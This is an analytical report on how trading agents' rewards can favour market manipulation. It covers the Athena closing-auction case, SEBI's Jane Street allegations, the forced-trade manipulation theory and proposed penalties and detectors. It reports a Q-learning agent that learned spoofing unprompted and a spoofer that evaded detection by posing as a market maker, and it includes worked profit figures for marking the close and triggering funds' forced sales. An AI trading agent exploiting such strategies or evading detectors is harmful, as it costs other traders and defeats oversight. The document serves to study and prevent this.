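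| | Shares | Average price paid | Auction price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early purchases | 4,000 | $100.00 | $100.60 | $2,400 |
| Late purchase | 6,000 | $100.42 | $100.60 | $1,080 |
| Total | 10,000 | $100.25 | $100.60 | $3,480 |

An execution reward for the late purchase alone would be −$2,520, its implementation shortfall against the $100 price. But the same purchase adds $6,000 to the proceeds of the auction sale. A reward that covers both orders is therefore $3,480 higher than it would be if the agent had bought all its shares early at $100.

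Even the late shares are profitable by themselves. Selling them in the auction does not undo the rise, although Fischel and Ross argued that it would, because the buyers placed their orders before the price moved. Those with market-on-close orders agreed to pay whatever the closing price turned out to be. As with a closing-price contract, a higher κ shrinks the push without eliminating it.

Other traders can lose much more than the agent gains. If the auction also matches 40,000 shares between other buyers and sellers, the 60-cent rise costs those buyers an extra $24,000. That money goes to the other sellers, so the agent's reward doesn't include it.

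The SEC's order gives an example with real prices, and the forum discussion quotes part of it. Athena entered its sell orders about half a second after the 3:50 notice. About three seconds after 4 p.m., it sold 233,979 shares in the auction at $23.61. That was three cents above the best ask just before Gravy began, a difference of $7,019 on a sale of about $5.5 million.

The published extracts do not give the number or prices of Athena's late purchases in this example, so the cost of pushing up the price has to be estimated. If Athena bought 60% of the shares in the last two seconds, at an average of 1.5 cents above the earlier ask, it paid about $2,100 extra and made a net gain of $4,900. If it paid $23.61 for each of those shares, its net gain was $2,800. Both estimates assume that the price would otherwise have stayed at $23.58, although other buyers may have contributed to the rise.

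The extracts do not give Athena's total profit from Gravy either. Zero Hedge wrote that the firm made millions but offered no evidence. The nearest figure is from August 2008, before the period covered by the charges, when an analyst reported that an early version of Gravy had made $5,300 in a day on 33 stocks, or about $160 per stock. The order refers to the closing prices of "tens of thousands of stocks", which presumably counts the same stock again on different days. At $160 each, 20,000 closing prices would have earned $3.2 million, so a total in the millions is plausible. But the day in August may have been unusually good, since a manager replied to the analyst's email by joking about going to Las Vegas.

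### What the internal messages showed

Athena's staff measured the price impact of their own trades. In August 2008 they made a spreadsheet showing how much Gravy moved each stock's price on average. The analyst's email that month also gave the day's largest moves as 12 cents in one stock and 0.41% in another.

Athena also treated a lack of price impact as a problem. In April 2009 a manager reviewed trading in which Gravy had done only about a quarter of the accumulation and had not moved the price, and told colleagues to "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size". Themis Trading's *Athena* (2014) quotes another message, a complaint that without the late "blast" Athena had supplied shares "with no price impact at all". An impact penalty would have been zero for those trades, which Athena considered failures because they left the auction price unchanged.

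According to another message, Gravy could be aggressive if the firm was certain its auction order would fill. If the order in the numerical market doesn't fill, the agent has overpaid by $2,520 and still has 10,000 shares to sell. Selling them in ten trades the next morning, after the price has returned to $100, costs another $5,200. To break even, the agent needs its order to fill about 69% of the time. If it fills completely 98% of the time, the average profit is about $3,260.

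Athena also worried about regulators. Nasdaq sent an automated alert that it would report suspicious orders around the open and close. Athena's chief technology officer forwarded it to two managers and wrote, "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose." According to the SEC's order, Athena avoided moving prices too far partly because it feared scrutiny. An impact formula doesn't include that fear, so an agent trained only on trading profit would keep pushing the price further until additional purchases cost more than they earned.

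### Limits of the case

Athena agreed to pay $1 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also censured the firm and ordered it not to violate US securities fraud law again. Themis Trading considered the penalty far too small, pointing out that in 2003 the SEC had fined another firm $450,000 for helping one customer mark the close in a single stock.

Athena settled, so no court tested the SEC's account. *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (Fletcher, 2019) discusses a case that did reach judgment. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, accused Don Wilson and the trading firm DRW of manipulating the settlement price of an interest-rate futures contract by placing bids for it. The CFTC lost in November 2018, when the court refused to base liability on intent without proof that the price was artificial or the market inefficient.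 Different rules applied to Athena, and the SEC found that Athena's trades produced artificial prices. But a court might still have asked how much of each price move Athena had caused.

Evidence of intent could also be harder to find if a program had learned the strategy by itself. A law firm's summary of the case on Mondaq, *US SEC brings first enforcement action for market manipulation*, advises trading firms to document legitimate reasons for their trading patterns, because intent may be difficult to disprove. A firm that had trained a neural network might have no reason to document except that late buying raised the reward.

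The case is evidence that the profit existed in a real market, but not that a learning agent would find it, because people designed Gravy and decided how aggressively it should trade. To find the profit, an agent would have to be able to trade both before and in the auction, and its reward would have to include both sets of trades.

Price noise would probably be a smaller obstacle to learning this strategy than to learning momentum ignition. Suppose the stock in the SEC's example had a daily volatility of 2%, and an agent made 40% of its purchases at 3:50 and the rest in the last two seconds. Random price moves would give its profit a standard deviation of about $7,100. If its profit averaged $4,900, that average would be two standard errors above zero after about nine auctions, and Nasdaq holds thousands every day. But the agent would have to train in a live market, or in a simulator where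 its last trades could move the auction price.

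## Jane Street and the Indian index options case

India's securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), accuses Jane Street, a US firm that trades with its own money, of moving the prices of bank shares at a loss to earn far more on options tied to an index of those shares. The alleged trading involved two markets, whereas Athena made its money on the same shares whose prices it pushed. Jane Street denies the accusation and says it was doing ordinary arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive.

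SEBI began looking at Jane Street in April 2024, after press reports of a lawsuit in which the firm accused others of using its secret strategy for Indian options. SEBI made its accusations on 3 July 2025 in a 105-page interim order, included in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). It put the unlawful gains at ₹48.4 billion, or about $570 million according to Fortune (2025).

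### Index options and expiry days

The Bank Nifty index tracks the shares of 12 Indian banks. A call option on the index pays the amount by which the index finishes above a set level, called the strike, and a put option pays the amount by which it finishes below. Both payouts depend on the index's closing value on the day the options expire. That value is calculated from the volume-weighted average prices of the shares over the last 30 minutes of trading.

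Options about to expire cost little for the exposure they provide. In SEBI's example, ₹1 spent on options the day before expiry gains or loses as much from a small price move as ₹100 of shares. SEBI therefore measures an option position by its cash equivalent, the value of shares that would gain or lose the same amount from a small price move.

On 17 January 2024, an expiry day, about 1.6 million people and firms traded Bank Nifty options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the index's top shares. Measured in cash equivalents, turnover in the options was 353 times turnover in the index's 12 shares. SEBI alleges that Jane Street moved prices in the much smaller market for the shares and profited from its options.

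### One day's trading

The index opened at 46,574 on 17 January, 3% below its previous close, after HDFC Bank published disappointing results. Between 9:15 and 11:47, Jane Street bought bank shares and stock futures, contracts to trade shares at a set price on a later date. It accounted for 15–25% of the trading in nearly all of these shares. Over the same period it bought puts and sold calls on the index, positions that gain value when the index falls. From 11:49 until the close it sold shares and futures, and the index finished at 46,064.

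| 17 January 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shares and stock futures bought in the morning | ₹43.7 billion |
| Short position added through options in the morning (cash equivalent) | ₹321.1 billion |
| Shares and stock futures sold later | ₹53.7 billion |
| Loss on the day's trading in shares and futures | ₹0.62 billion |
| Profit on Bank Nifty options | ₹7.35 billion |

At 9:22, for example, a trader who bought the put with a strike of 47,000 for ₹121.55 and sold the call at the same strike for ₹308.05 received a net ₹186.50. At the close the put paid ₹935.55 and the call paid nothing, for a total profit of ₹1,122.05. If the index had been 100 points lower at 9:22, and option prices had moved with it, the profit would have been about ₹100 smaller.

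SEBI alleges that Jane Street gained both from its morning purchases, which held the index up, making calls more expensive and puts cheaper, and from its later sales, which pushed the index down before the options expired.

### What a stock-only reward would have recorded

Jane Street bought 4.46 million ICICI Bank shares that morning at an average of ₹997.30 and sold about the same number later at ₹983.30, losing roughly ₹62 million. Across all the shares and futures, it lost ₹616 million. An agent rewarded only for trading shares would have recorded a loss, while one rewarded for the firm's total profit would have recorded a gain of ₹6.73 billion.

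The loss on the shares would have had to be 12 times as large to cancel the profit on the options. Even then, a smaller push could have been profitable, as with any payoff outside the share account. The option position was so large that improving its average price by 0.2%, or about 90 index points, would have covered the loss on the shares.

These figures don't measure how much the push itself earned. The market fell during the day, so anyone who bought shares in the morning and sold them later would probably have lost money, and anyone short through options would have gained. SEBI still counted the entire option profit as unlawful. It also declined to subtract the share losses, citing an earlier tribunal ruling that a wrongdoer cannot deduct them.

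Over the longer period from January 2023 to March 2025, Jane Street also lost money on Indian shares and futures (₹76.9 billion) and made money on index options (₹432.9 billion). SEBI writes that the firm's trading systems were designed to reverse the morning's trades, but it does not allege that a program learned the strategy by itself.

### Heavy trading near the close

SEBI alleges that Jane Street used the buy-then-reverse pattern, or its mirror image, on 15 expiry days and what SEBI calls "extended marking the close" on six others.

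| Alleged pattern | Days | Profit on options |
|---|---|---|
| Trading shares and futures early, then reversing | 15 Bank Nifty expiry days, August 2023 to July 2024 | ₹39.1 billion |
| Heavy trading near the close | 3 Bank Nifty expiry days, October 2023 to July 2024 | ₹5.6 billion |
| Heavy trading near the close | 3 expiry days for the broader Nifty index, May 2025 | ₹3.7 billion |

Jane Street sold ₹28 billion of bank shares, stock futures and index futures in the last hour of trading on 10 July 2024. Its sales made up more than a third of all trading in the stock futures. Meanwhile, its short position in options grew from ₹272 billion to ₹442 billion, so a lower close would have increased its profit.

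SEBI writes that the index fell sharply in the last 45 to 60 minutes that day, but its own data show no such fall. During Jane Street's sales, the index future started at 52,283, never dropped below 52,252 and ended at 52,312. The sales may have prevented a larger rise, but to show this SEBI would need to estimate where the index would otherwise have closed.

In February 2025, on SEBI's instructions, the National Stock Exchange wrote to Jane Street that its trading appeared manipulative and told it to avoid large option positions and the suspect pattern. SEBI says that in the last two hours of trading on 15 May, Jane Street bought ₹49.1 billion of stock futures and ₹25.1 billion of index futures while building a large option position that would gain from a higher close. It did not trade the shares themselves this time, which SEBI interprets as an attempt to appear compliant.

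### The arbitrage defence

Jane Street's defence is that it was trading the difference between two prices for the same index. Buying a call and selling a put with the same strike is equivalent to agreeing to buy the index at that strike. Option prices therefore imply a level for the index, which on expiry day is approximately

implied index = strike + call price − put price

When the index level implied by option prices is higher than the index calculated from share prices, an arbitrageur can sell the index through options and buy the shares. Jane Street did both on the morning of 17 January, and the prices in SEBI's order show that such a gap existed.

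| Minute | Index from share prices | Index implied by the 47,000 options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:16 | 46,879 | 47,180 | 300 |
| 9:18 | 47,060 | 47,178 | 118 |
| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

The gap almost closed within eight minutes, as it should under arbitrage. The calls also fell from ₹479.90 to ₹308.05 as the index rose. If option buyers had simply followed the index up, as SEBI's account suggests, the calls should have become more expensive. Out-of-date share prices may explain some of the gap in the first minute, but the gap is still the best evidence in the order for Jane Street's explanation.

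Arbitrage would also explain several features that SEBI finds suspicious. An arbitrageur has to buy quickly, before the gap closes. It has to sell the shares once the options are closed or expire, and selling them during the last half hour matches the sale price to the price used to settle the options. When the index falls, the shares lose money and the options gain, so a loss on the shares alone doesn't show that buying them was irrational. In August 2024 Jane Street told SEBI that its trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta" or "manage overall delta" (delta is exposure to moves in the index).

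SEBI's choice of days also weakens its argument from the losses. It started with the 30 days on which Jane Street made the most from Bank Nifty options, then narrowed them mainly to expiry days with suspicious trading. A genuine hedge would tend to lose money on days when the options made large profits. The 18 Bank Nifty days in the order account for about a quarter of Jane Street's profit on those options over the period, and SEBI had not yet investigated the rest.

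### Evidence that could distinguish arbitrage from manipulation

The size of the option position is the biggest problem for the defence. In a complete arbitrage, Jane Street would have bought as much of the index in shares and futures as it sold through options. On the morning of 17 January it bought only 14% as much, which left it with about ₹277 billion of additional exposure to a fall in the index. Options expiring later could have offset this, but Jane Street made roughly ₹0.7 billion on those as well. Most of its profit therefore seems to have come from being short while the index fell.

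Betting on a fall is legal, and a firm could do it alongside some arbitrage. Investigators could test this by calculating the gap between the two index levels throughout the morning and checking whether Jane Street stopped buying when the gap closed. By 9:22 it had bought ₹5.7 billion of the six largest banks' shares and futures, a small part of the morning's total. The order's table has no option prices between 9:22 and 15:29, so it doesn't show whether the gap reopened while Jane Street kept buying.

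The order of the trades would also help distinguish hedging from pushing the index. A program hedging its options would buy shares while selling the options or just after, and would try to pay as little as possible. A program pushing the index would tend to buy shares first and sell options after the price had risen. The firm's code and internal messages could show whether it treated price impact as a cost or as the purpose of the trades. The SEC had such messages in the Athena case, whereas SEBI bases its findings on trading patterns.

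Investigators would need to know Jane Street's full position at 14:30 on 10 July 2024 to tell whether its sales near the close added to a bet on a fall or unwound a hedge. Selling shares while short through options normally adds to the bet rather than hedging it. But if Jane Street had bought those shares or futures earlier to offset its options, it would have needed to sell them as the options expired.

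SEBI's main measure of price impact can't settle the question. It compares the price of each Jane Street trade with the price of the trade before it and adds up the differences. By this measure, the firm's morning purchases on 17 January pushed the index up by 49,048 points, which is more than the index's value, while everyone else's trades pushed it down by 49,194 points.

The totals are this large because the measure adds up every temporary price move. Suppose a buyer pays ₹100.05, a seller then accepts ₹100, and this happens 1,000 times. The buyer's total impact would be ₹50 by this measure, even though the price ends where it started. The result shows that Jane Street bought aggressively, which an arbitrageur in a hurry would also do. To estimate how much the purchases helped its option trades, SEBI would have to measure how much of the price rise lasted.

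### Where the case stands

The July 2025 order barred four Jane Street companies from the Indian market and required them to put the ₹48.4 billion into escrow. SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) confirmed that most of the restrictions would end once they had done so. The firm deposited the money, and SEBI lifted the trading ban.

Jane Street then took its case to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI's decisions. It argued that investigations by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the exchange's warning letter of February 2025, although the exchange sent the letter on SEBI's instructions.

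Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the dispute in late 2026 is over the firm's request for order logs showing times, prices, quantities and counterparties. SEBI replied that it had already provided the material it relied on, and that the counterparties' identities were irrelevant because it does not allege collusion. SEBI also accused the firm of seeking an "absurd" amount of data, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe* (2026). On 21 October the tribunal reserved its decision on the request.

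In September 2026, SEBI acted against two related Indian entities over a similar pattern of trading. SEBI says they used alternating futures trades to distort the prices of less liquid stocks and profit on options (The New Indian Express, *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, 2026). Jane Street separately faces Indian tax demands on its derivative profits (India Briefing, *Jane Street India Tax Dispute*, 2026).

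By early December 2026, no final order, settlement or ruling on the documents had been reported. SEBI has found a prima facie case, meaning that the evidence at first sight was strong enough to justify temporary measures. In October it told the tribunal that the matter was still under investigation. No court or tribunal has ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the market.

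## Proposals for pricing the reactions of other traders

A higher impact charge can stop an agent from fooling trend followers, but the designer has to guess how strongly the followers react, and honest traders pay the higher charge too. Charging the agent for the reactions themselves would be more precise. This is easiest when the other traders follow a published rule, because the designer can then calculate how they will react.

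### Traders who have to follow a rule

Some traders must buy or sell after certain price changes. A broker may demand more collateral after prices become volatile, and a fund may have promised to hold fewer shares when its measured risk rises. *Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints* (Nicolai and Risteska, 2025) shows that such rules can make round trips profitable even in a market that satisfies Huberman and Stanzl's condition.

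Their simplest example has two dates and only temporary impact. The agent buys Q shares on the first date and sells them on the second. For each share the agent bought, a rule forces other traders to buy k shares on the second date. The agent's profit is

profit = κ(k − 2)Q²

Suppose κ is $0.20 per 10,000 shares and k is 3. The agent buys 10,000 shares at $100.20. When it sells them, other traders are buying 30,000, so the price is $100.40 and the agent makes $2,000. If k were zero, it would sell at $99.80 and lose $4,000. Huberman and Stanzl's condition covers only the case where k is zero.

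A less liquid market makes this trade more profitable, because κ multiplies the whole formula. A surcharge applied only in the reward can still remove the profit, but it would have to be $0.10 per 10,000 shares when k is 3 and $0.30 when k is 5.

Real rules can force trades on many dates, and those trades move prices and force more trades. Let u be the list of the agent's orders, one for each date. Let G be the matrix that turns everyone's orders into price changes, and K the matrix that gives the forced sales resulting from everyone's purchases. Total orders are then (1 + K)⁻¹u, and

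expected cost = uᵀG(1 + K)⁻¹u

Setting K to zero gives the older condition. Nicolai and Risteska prove in their Theorem 1 that the market is free of manipulation if and only if this cost is nonnegative for every u that sums to zero. A computer can check every such u at once by finding the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, which is negative exactly when some round trip makes money. The theorem uses a linear approximation to the rule, but they also prove that if a market fails the test, some small enough round trip is profitable under the exact rule.

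### Volatility targets and the capacity test

Nicolai and Risteska apply the test to indices that aim for constant volatility, which banks and insurers build into savings products. The index's share in the risky asset is the target volatility divided by the volatility measured over a recent period, often 20 days. When measured volatility rises, anyone tracking the index has to sell some of the risky asset.

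An attacker can raise measured volatility without building up a large position, by pushing the price up one day and back down the next. Both moves increase the measure because it squares them. The table shows the effect of two 2% moves on a $100 million fund with a daily volatility target of 0.5%.

| | Calm market | Volatile market |
|---|---|---|
| Typical daily move | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Measured volatility after the two moves | 0.79% | 1.56% |
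| Risky assets before | $100 million | $33.3 million |
| Forced sale | $36.8 million | $1.2 million |

The calm market is more vulnerable because the fund holds more and its measure is easier to move. The two moves drop out of the calculation 20 days later, and the fund then buys back what it sold. The fund's rule is public, so the attacker knows both dates in advance.

Once a forced sale is certain, an attacker with plenty of time to sell afterwards profits most by buying about half of the shares. If the fund has to sell 10,000 shares in the numerical market, and we ignore permanent impact, the attacker buys 5,000 of them at $99.90 a share and makes nearly $500. Buying the shares helps the fund, which would otherwise have received $99.80 a share, but the attacker harms the fund by causing the sale.

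The capacity test determines how large such funds can become before manipulation becomes profitable. A larger group of funds trades more for the same change in price, so Nicolai and Risteska increase the group's size until some round trip makes a profit. They measure size in days of average trading volume in the risky asset and give the attacker 126 trading days.

| Risky assets in the fund | Largest size that passes in every simulated state | Share of states that fail at a size of one day's volume |
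|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.165 days | 66.8% |
| 2 | 0.125 days | 88.8% |
| 4 | 0.122 days | 94.0% |
| 8 | 0.230 days | 78.8% |

For an exchange-traded fund with $600 billion in assets and $5 billion of daily trading, the limit of 0.165 days allows about $1 billion of volatility-controlled money. For comparison, they cite a European Central Bank estimate that volatility-targeting and similar strategies may hold as much as $2 trillion worldwide, though spread over many assets.

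These limits are probably too strict as a guide to real danger. A market fails the test if any round trip has a positive expected profit, however small, and the test counts no trading cost except price impact. A bid-ask spread would eliminate the smallest of these profits. The failure rates also come from simulated market states, so they don't measure how often a real market is open to manipulation.

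If a fund's rule makes it respond to prices immediately, a tiny price change can force a huge trade. Nicolai and Risteska find that adding a delay to the rule prevents this. But they cite a proof by Nicolai that no risk-sensitive rule based on prices can guarantee both continuous liquidity and freedom from manipulation.

Nicolai and Risteska present the condition as a way to screen markets, but their profit formula also suggests a charge for a reward. With temporary impact only,

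expected profit = −κ Σ (agent's order)² − κ Σ (agent's order × forced order)

The first term is always a cost, so any profit comes from the second. In the example with k at 3, the terms are −$4,000 and $6,000. Subtracting the second term from the reward would leave the agent with a $4,000 loss. The designer should subtract only the part due to forced orders that the agent caused, to avoid discouraging agents from buying when someone else has to sell anyway.

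The same idea works for the trend followers in the numerical market. Subtracting the $5,000 that their trades added lowers the agent's reward from $1,000 to −$4,000, and the charge grows with the profit whatever the size of the trade. But ordinary followers don't publish a rule, so a firm trading in a live market has to estimate how they will behave, whereas a simulator's designer already knows.

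### Charging for the price move itself

A simpler proposal is to charge the agent for displacing the price, whether or not the agent lost money from the displacement. Displacement is the difference between the actual price and what the price would have been without the agent's orders, so it includes other traders' reactions. For example, the designer might charge $10,000 for each dollar of the largest displacement.

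| Trade in the numerical market | Result before the charge | Displacement | Charge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip of 10,000 shares with followers (φ = 5,000) | $1,000 | $1.50 | $15,000 | −$14,000 |
| Best push on the close with a contract on 10,000 units | $3,571 | $0.71 | $7,143 | −$3,571 |
| Honest purchase of 10,000 shares in ten trades | −$5,200 | $1.00 | $10,000 | −$15,200 |

This charge stops the agent from pushing the closing price, which no finite κ could do. The contract pays an extra $10,000 for every dollar the price rises, and the charge deducts all of it, so even the smallest push loses money. The charge has to match the largest contract the firm might hold. If the agent held 20,000 units, the charge would cancel only half of the extra payout, and the agent could again make $3,571.

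The charge is less reliable against momentum ignition because the followers' contribution grows with the square of the trade's size. The round trip becomes profitable again above 150,000 shares. That threshold falls to about 33,000 shares if the agent splits each order into ten and the followers react only after it has finished buying and again after it has finished selling. A designer would therefore also need to limit the agent's position.

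To calculate displacement, the designer has to know what the price would have been without the agent. In a simulator, the designer can replay the same session without the agent's orders, but the other traders' random choices might diverge, which would require averaging many replays. In a live market, nobody can observe that price, and estimating it from λ alone would leave out the followers' $0.50 in the table.

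Of the experiments described earlier, Hafsi and Vittori's penalty for depth comes closest to this charge. It probably counts the price levels an order clears. It covers only direct impact, and they used it on an agent that could only buy, so their experiment doesn't test whether such a charge prevents manipulation.

### Informed trading is supposed to move prices

The main objection to a displacement charge is that markets need some traders to move prices. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech to the University of Exeter Business School, Hall (2024) describes a market as a system for turning information into prices. Value traders look for information that the price doesn't yet reflect, and trading on it moves the price towards fair value. A displacement charge treats them the same as flow traders, who predict what others will buy and sell and may push the price further from fair value.

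A displacement charge could deter informed trading. In the earlier example from Kyle's model, the insider's best order of 1,000 shares moves the price ten cents, halfway to the true value, and earns $100 on average. A charge of $10,000 per dollar of displacement would add $1,000 to the cost of that order, so the insider would not trade. At that rate, an informed trader would ignore every pricing error smaller than $1.

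Reducing the charge to $1,000 per dollar would lower that threshold to ten cents. The insider would then buy 500 shares and correct a quarter of the error instead of half. But an agent with 10,000 contract units could still make about $2,900 by moving the closing price. Other informed traders could correct the errors the agent ignored if only one firm used the charge, but prices would contain less information if most firms did.

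The charge also penalizes honest traders who place large orders. The buyer in the last row of the table pays $10,000 more than the true cost and can't avoid the excess by trading slowly, because permanent impact leaves the price $1 higher under any schedule. The charge therefore makes a large order more expensive without helping the agent learn how to trade it.

Charging only for price displacement that later reverses might be an improvement. Real information should move the price permanently, whereas the effect of trades meant to push the closing price typically fades. But the impact of an uninformed order also fades, so a pension fund that sells shares to pay its members would look much like a manipulator by this measure, even though it gains nothing from lowering the price.

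A designer who knew the fair value could charge the agent only for moving the price away from it. Many simulators contain a fair value, so this would be possible in training. The designer would still have to decide how to treat large honest orders, which can push the price away from fair value even when the trader doesn't intend to exploit the move.

### A detector of manipulation in the reward

Another approach is to penalize behaviour that looks like manipulation. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tests this on spoofing, in which a trader buys shares and then places bids just below the best bid. Other traders take these bids as a sign of demand and raise their prices. The spoofer then sells its shares and cancels the bids.

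An Almgren–Chriss penalty applies only to shares the agent buys or sells, so it would charge nothing for those bids, which never trade. Raising κ might make the whole round trip unprofitable, but the deceptive orders would still incur no penalty.

Byrd first tested a hand-written spoofer in a simulated market with 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast traders who predicted price moves from the order book. The tests covered 1,160 simulated days, including 200 with the spoofer in an honest mode. Spoofing was profitable, and the fast traders lost. The ordinary traders did slightly better, presumably because the fast traders had been exploiting them. Smaller fake orders drew weaker reactions and earned less.

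Byrd then trained a neural network to recognize spoofing. Its input was 20 consecutive actions by one trader, each described by its type, direction, price and quantity, and its output was a score between 0 and 1. About 3.2% of the 2.6 million sequences came from the spoofer. The order of actions matters because an honest trader might place, fill and cancel the same orders in a different sequence.

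Next, Byrd replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning agent whose reward was its trading profit minus a small fee for each message to the exchange. It could buy immediately, bid below the market, sell, cancel its bids, renew them or wait. It learned to spoof without any instruction to, and nothing in its reward favoured fake orders. However, the small set of actions made the strategy easier to find, and the fast traders couldn't learn from their losses.

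Byrd tried two ways of using the detector's score, Θ, to discourage this. The first changes the reward for a profitable sale:

new reward = profit × (1 − Θ)

If the agent makes $400 and the detector gives a score of 0.9, the reward is $40. Unlike an impact penalty, this reduction is proportional to the profit, so a larger trade with the same score loses the same fraction of its profit. But spoofing can still earn a higher reward than honest trading. If spoofing makes $1,000 and honest trading makes $10, a score of 0.95 leaves $50 for spoofing. The score would have to be above 0.99 for honest trading to earn the higher reward.

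The second method changes how the agent chooses actions. The agent normally picks an action with a probability proportional to e^value, where value is its estimate of future reward. Byrd multiplies that value by (1 − Θ), with Θ calculated as if the agent had already taken the action. Suppose spoofing has a value of 2 and an honest action has a value of 1. If Θ is 0.9 for spoofing and 0 for the honest action, the chance of spoofing falls from 73% to 31%.

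As written, the formula can make spoofing more likely when values are negative. If spoofing has a value of −2 and the honest action −1, the same scores raise the chance of spoofing from 27% to 69%, because multiplying −2 by 0.1 raises it to −0.2. A designer could avoid this by subtracting a penalty from the value instead of multiplying it.

Byrd reports that the guided agent stayed profitable while avoiding spoofing that would have earned it more. This is the most direct evidence that a designer can teach a trading agent to give up a manipulative profit. But the agent faced a detector trained on one hand-written strategy in the same simulated market. An agent under stronger pressure to earn money might find a kind of spoofing that the detector misses. Byrd cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which a spoofing program learned to avoid detection by disguising itself as a market maker.

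*From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* (Warlick, 2024), a follow-up supervised by Byrd, replaced the Q-table with a neural network. The new agent also learned to spoof, though it often found profitable strategies without spoofing. A detector based on transformers, the type of network behind large language models, trained faster than Byrd's and matched its accuracy of 99.9%. That accuracy is less impressive if spoofing is as rare as in Byrd's data, where a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 97% of the time.

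Several agents can also share the work of spoofing. Warlick points out that an outside investigator would then have to examine combinations of traders, and with 30 connections to an exchange there are more than a billion combinations. A firm that trains its own agents has an easier task because it knows which ones belong together.

Designers may also be able to predict spoofing before training. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas derive conditions under which a market-making algorithm will learn to spoof. The algorithm spoofs more often when the market maker is more tolerant of the risk in its holdings. A designer could therefore affect manipulation by changing the reward's penalty for risk, even without changing its penalty for price impact.

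Detectors for other strategies would need more information. Momentum ignition can consist of ordinary purchases followed by ordinary sales, so detecting it would require knowing how much of the price rise the agent caused. Detecting a push on the close would also require information about the firm's contracts. Someone also has to label the examples, and SEBI and Jane Street still disagree about which label fits the trades of 17 January 2024.

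### Simulators without profitable round trips

A designer can also remove manipulation from the simulator by choosing an impact model in which no round trip makes money. This adds no charge to the reward and requires no knowledge of real followers, but the designer must prove, or check with a thorough search, that the model rules out profitable round trips for every schedule the agent could choose.

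In Aubert and colleagues' model for an option market maker, part of each trade's price impact is permanent and the rest fades. They prove that the model allows no profitable round trips in the underlying share, and that a trader who wants to sell can't lower the cost by adding purchases along the way.

In the model, each hedging purchase temporarily raises the rate at which other traders' buy orders arrive, and each of those orders raises it again. One order must directly trigger fewer than one further order on average, so that the chain dies out. If the average is one half, a single purchase leads to one additional order in total. Every order also widens the spread, which makes it more expensive for the market maker to reverse its trade. Reactions from other traders therefore don't always make manipulation profitable.

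Such a simulator prevents an agent from exploiting errors like a badly chosen square root, but it can't remove followers from the real market. If real followers buy 5,000 shares for every dollar the price rises, an agent that keeps learning after deployment can find a profit that didn't exist in training. The guarantee covers only trades in the shares, so it doesn't stop an agent from moving the share price to change what a contract pays.

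Leaving followers out of training also makes honest execution more expensive. Suppose an agent in the numerical market buys 10,000 shares in two equal trades. The first raises the price by 50 cents, and followers with φ at 5,000 raise it by another 25 cents. The second trade then costs $1,250 more than it would have without followers. An agent trained without them would not learn about this extra cost and would split its orders too much. A designer could include followers only for agents that cannot reverse their trades.

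### Training and testing against market rules

Regulators have suggested making agents follow the law directly. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to financial stability. In the Exeter speech, he imagined a trading program called "Flo" that learns to predict other traders' orders. Flo might discover that it makes the most money in unstable markets and start to amplify shocks. Hall stressed that this was a possible future risk, not something already happening.

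Hall's proposals cover training, limits and testing:

- Firms should train trading agents to behave consistently with the regulatory rule book, correct any gap between the rules and the agent's behaviour, and keep reinforcing the rules so that the agent doesn't forget them.
- They should test agents in simulated markets with other learning agents, and constrain them with risk limits, stop-loss limits and a kill switch.
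- Stress tests should use scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, and should continue after deployment because the agent may change.

The first proposal is modeled on a method Anthropic published in 2022, in which a language model evaluates its own answers against a written constitution. Hall suggested that regulators or exchanges could require a trading agent's constitution to include their rules, but doubted that a new requirement was necessary, because trading managers are already responsible for what their algorithms do.

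A network that receives prices and produces orders can't read a rule book, so applying this method to trading would take more than supplying the text. A language model could read the rules and a log of the agent's orders, then score the agent's behaviour. The model would then work much like Byrd's detector. Hall reported no test of such a system on a trading agent.

The rules may also leave gaps. US law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades, and official guidance excludes merely reckless trading. Byrd concludes that a program that learned to spoof by accident might not break the rule. An agent trained to follow the rule exactly could still harm other traders.

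Hall also wanted tests that show whether an agent values compliance itself or has only learned not to get caught. A designer who trained an agent with one detector could check this by evaluating it with a second detector not used in training.

Stress tests would have to cover unusual markets. In the numerical market, a simple round trip is profitable only if φ, the number of shares followers buy for each dollar of price rise, exceeds 4,000. An agent tested with φ at 2,000 would have no reason to attempt one and would pass the test, but it might manipulate prices on a day when φ reached 8,000. Hall makes a similar point about Flo, whose incentive to amplify shocks could stay hidden on normal days.

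The stop-loss limit, one of Hall's safeguards, could make the problem worse for other firms. It forces an agent to sell after prices fall, the kind of automatic response that Nicolai and Risteska show others can exploit. If many firms gave their agents similar limits, an attacker could set off several at once. Hall acknowledges that similar stop-loss practices can lead to correlated selling. Firms could vary their limits and keep them secret, but they would still have to sell when prices fell far enough.

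Hall told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By April 2026 the Bank was running simulations focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). If those simulations measure how strongly AI agents follow one another, they could give designers an estimate of φ, which an impact formula can't supply.

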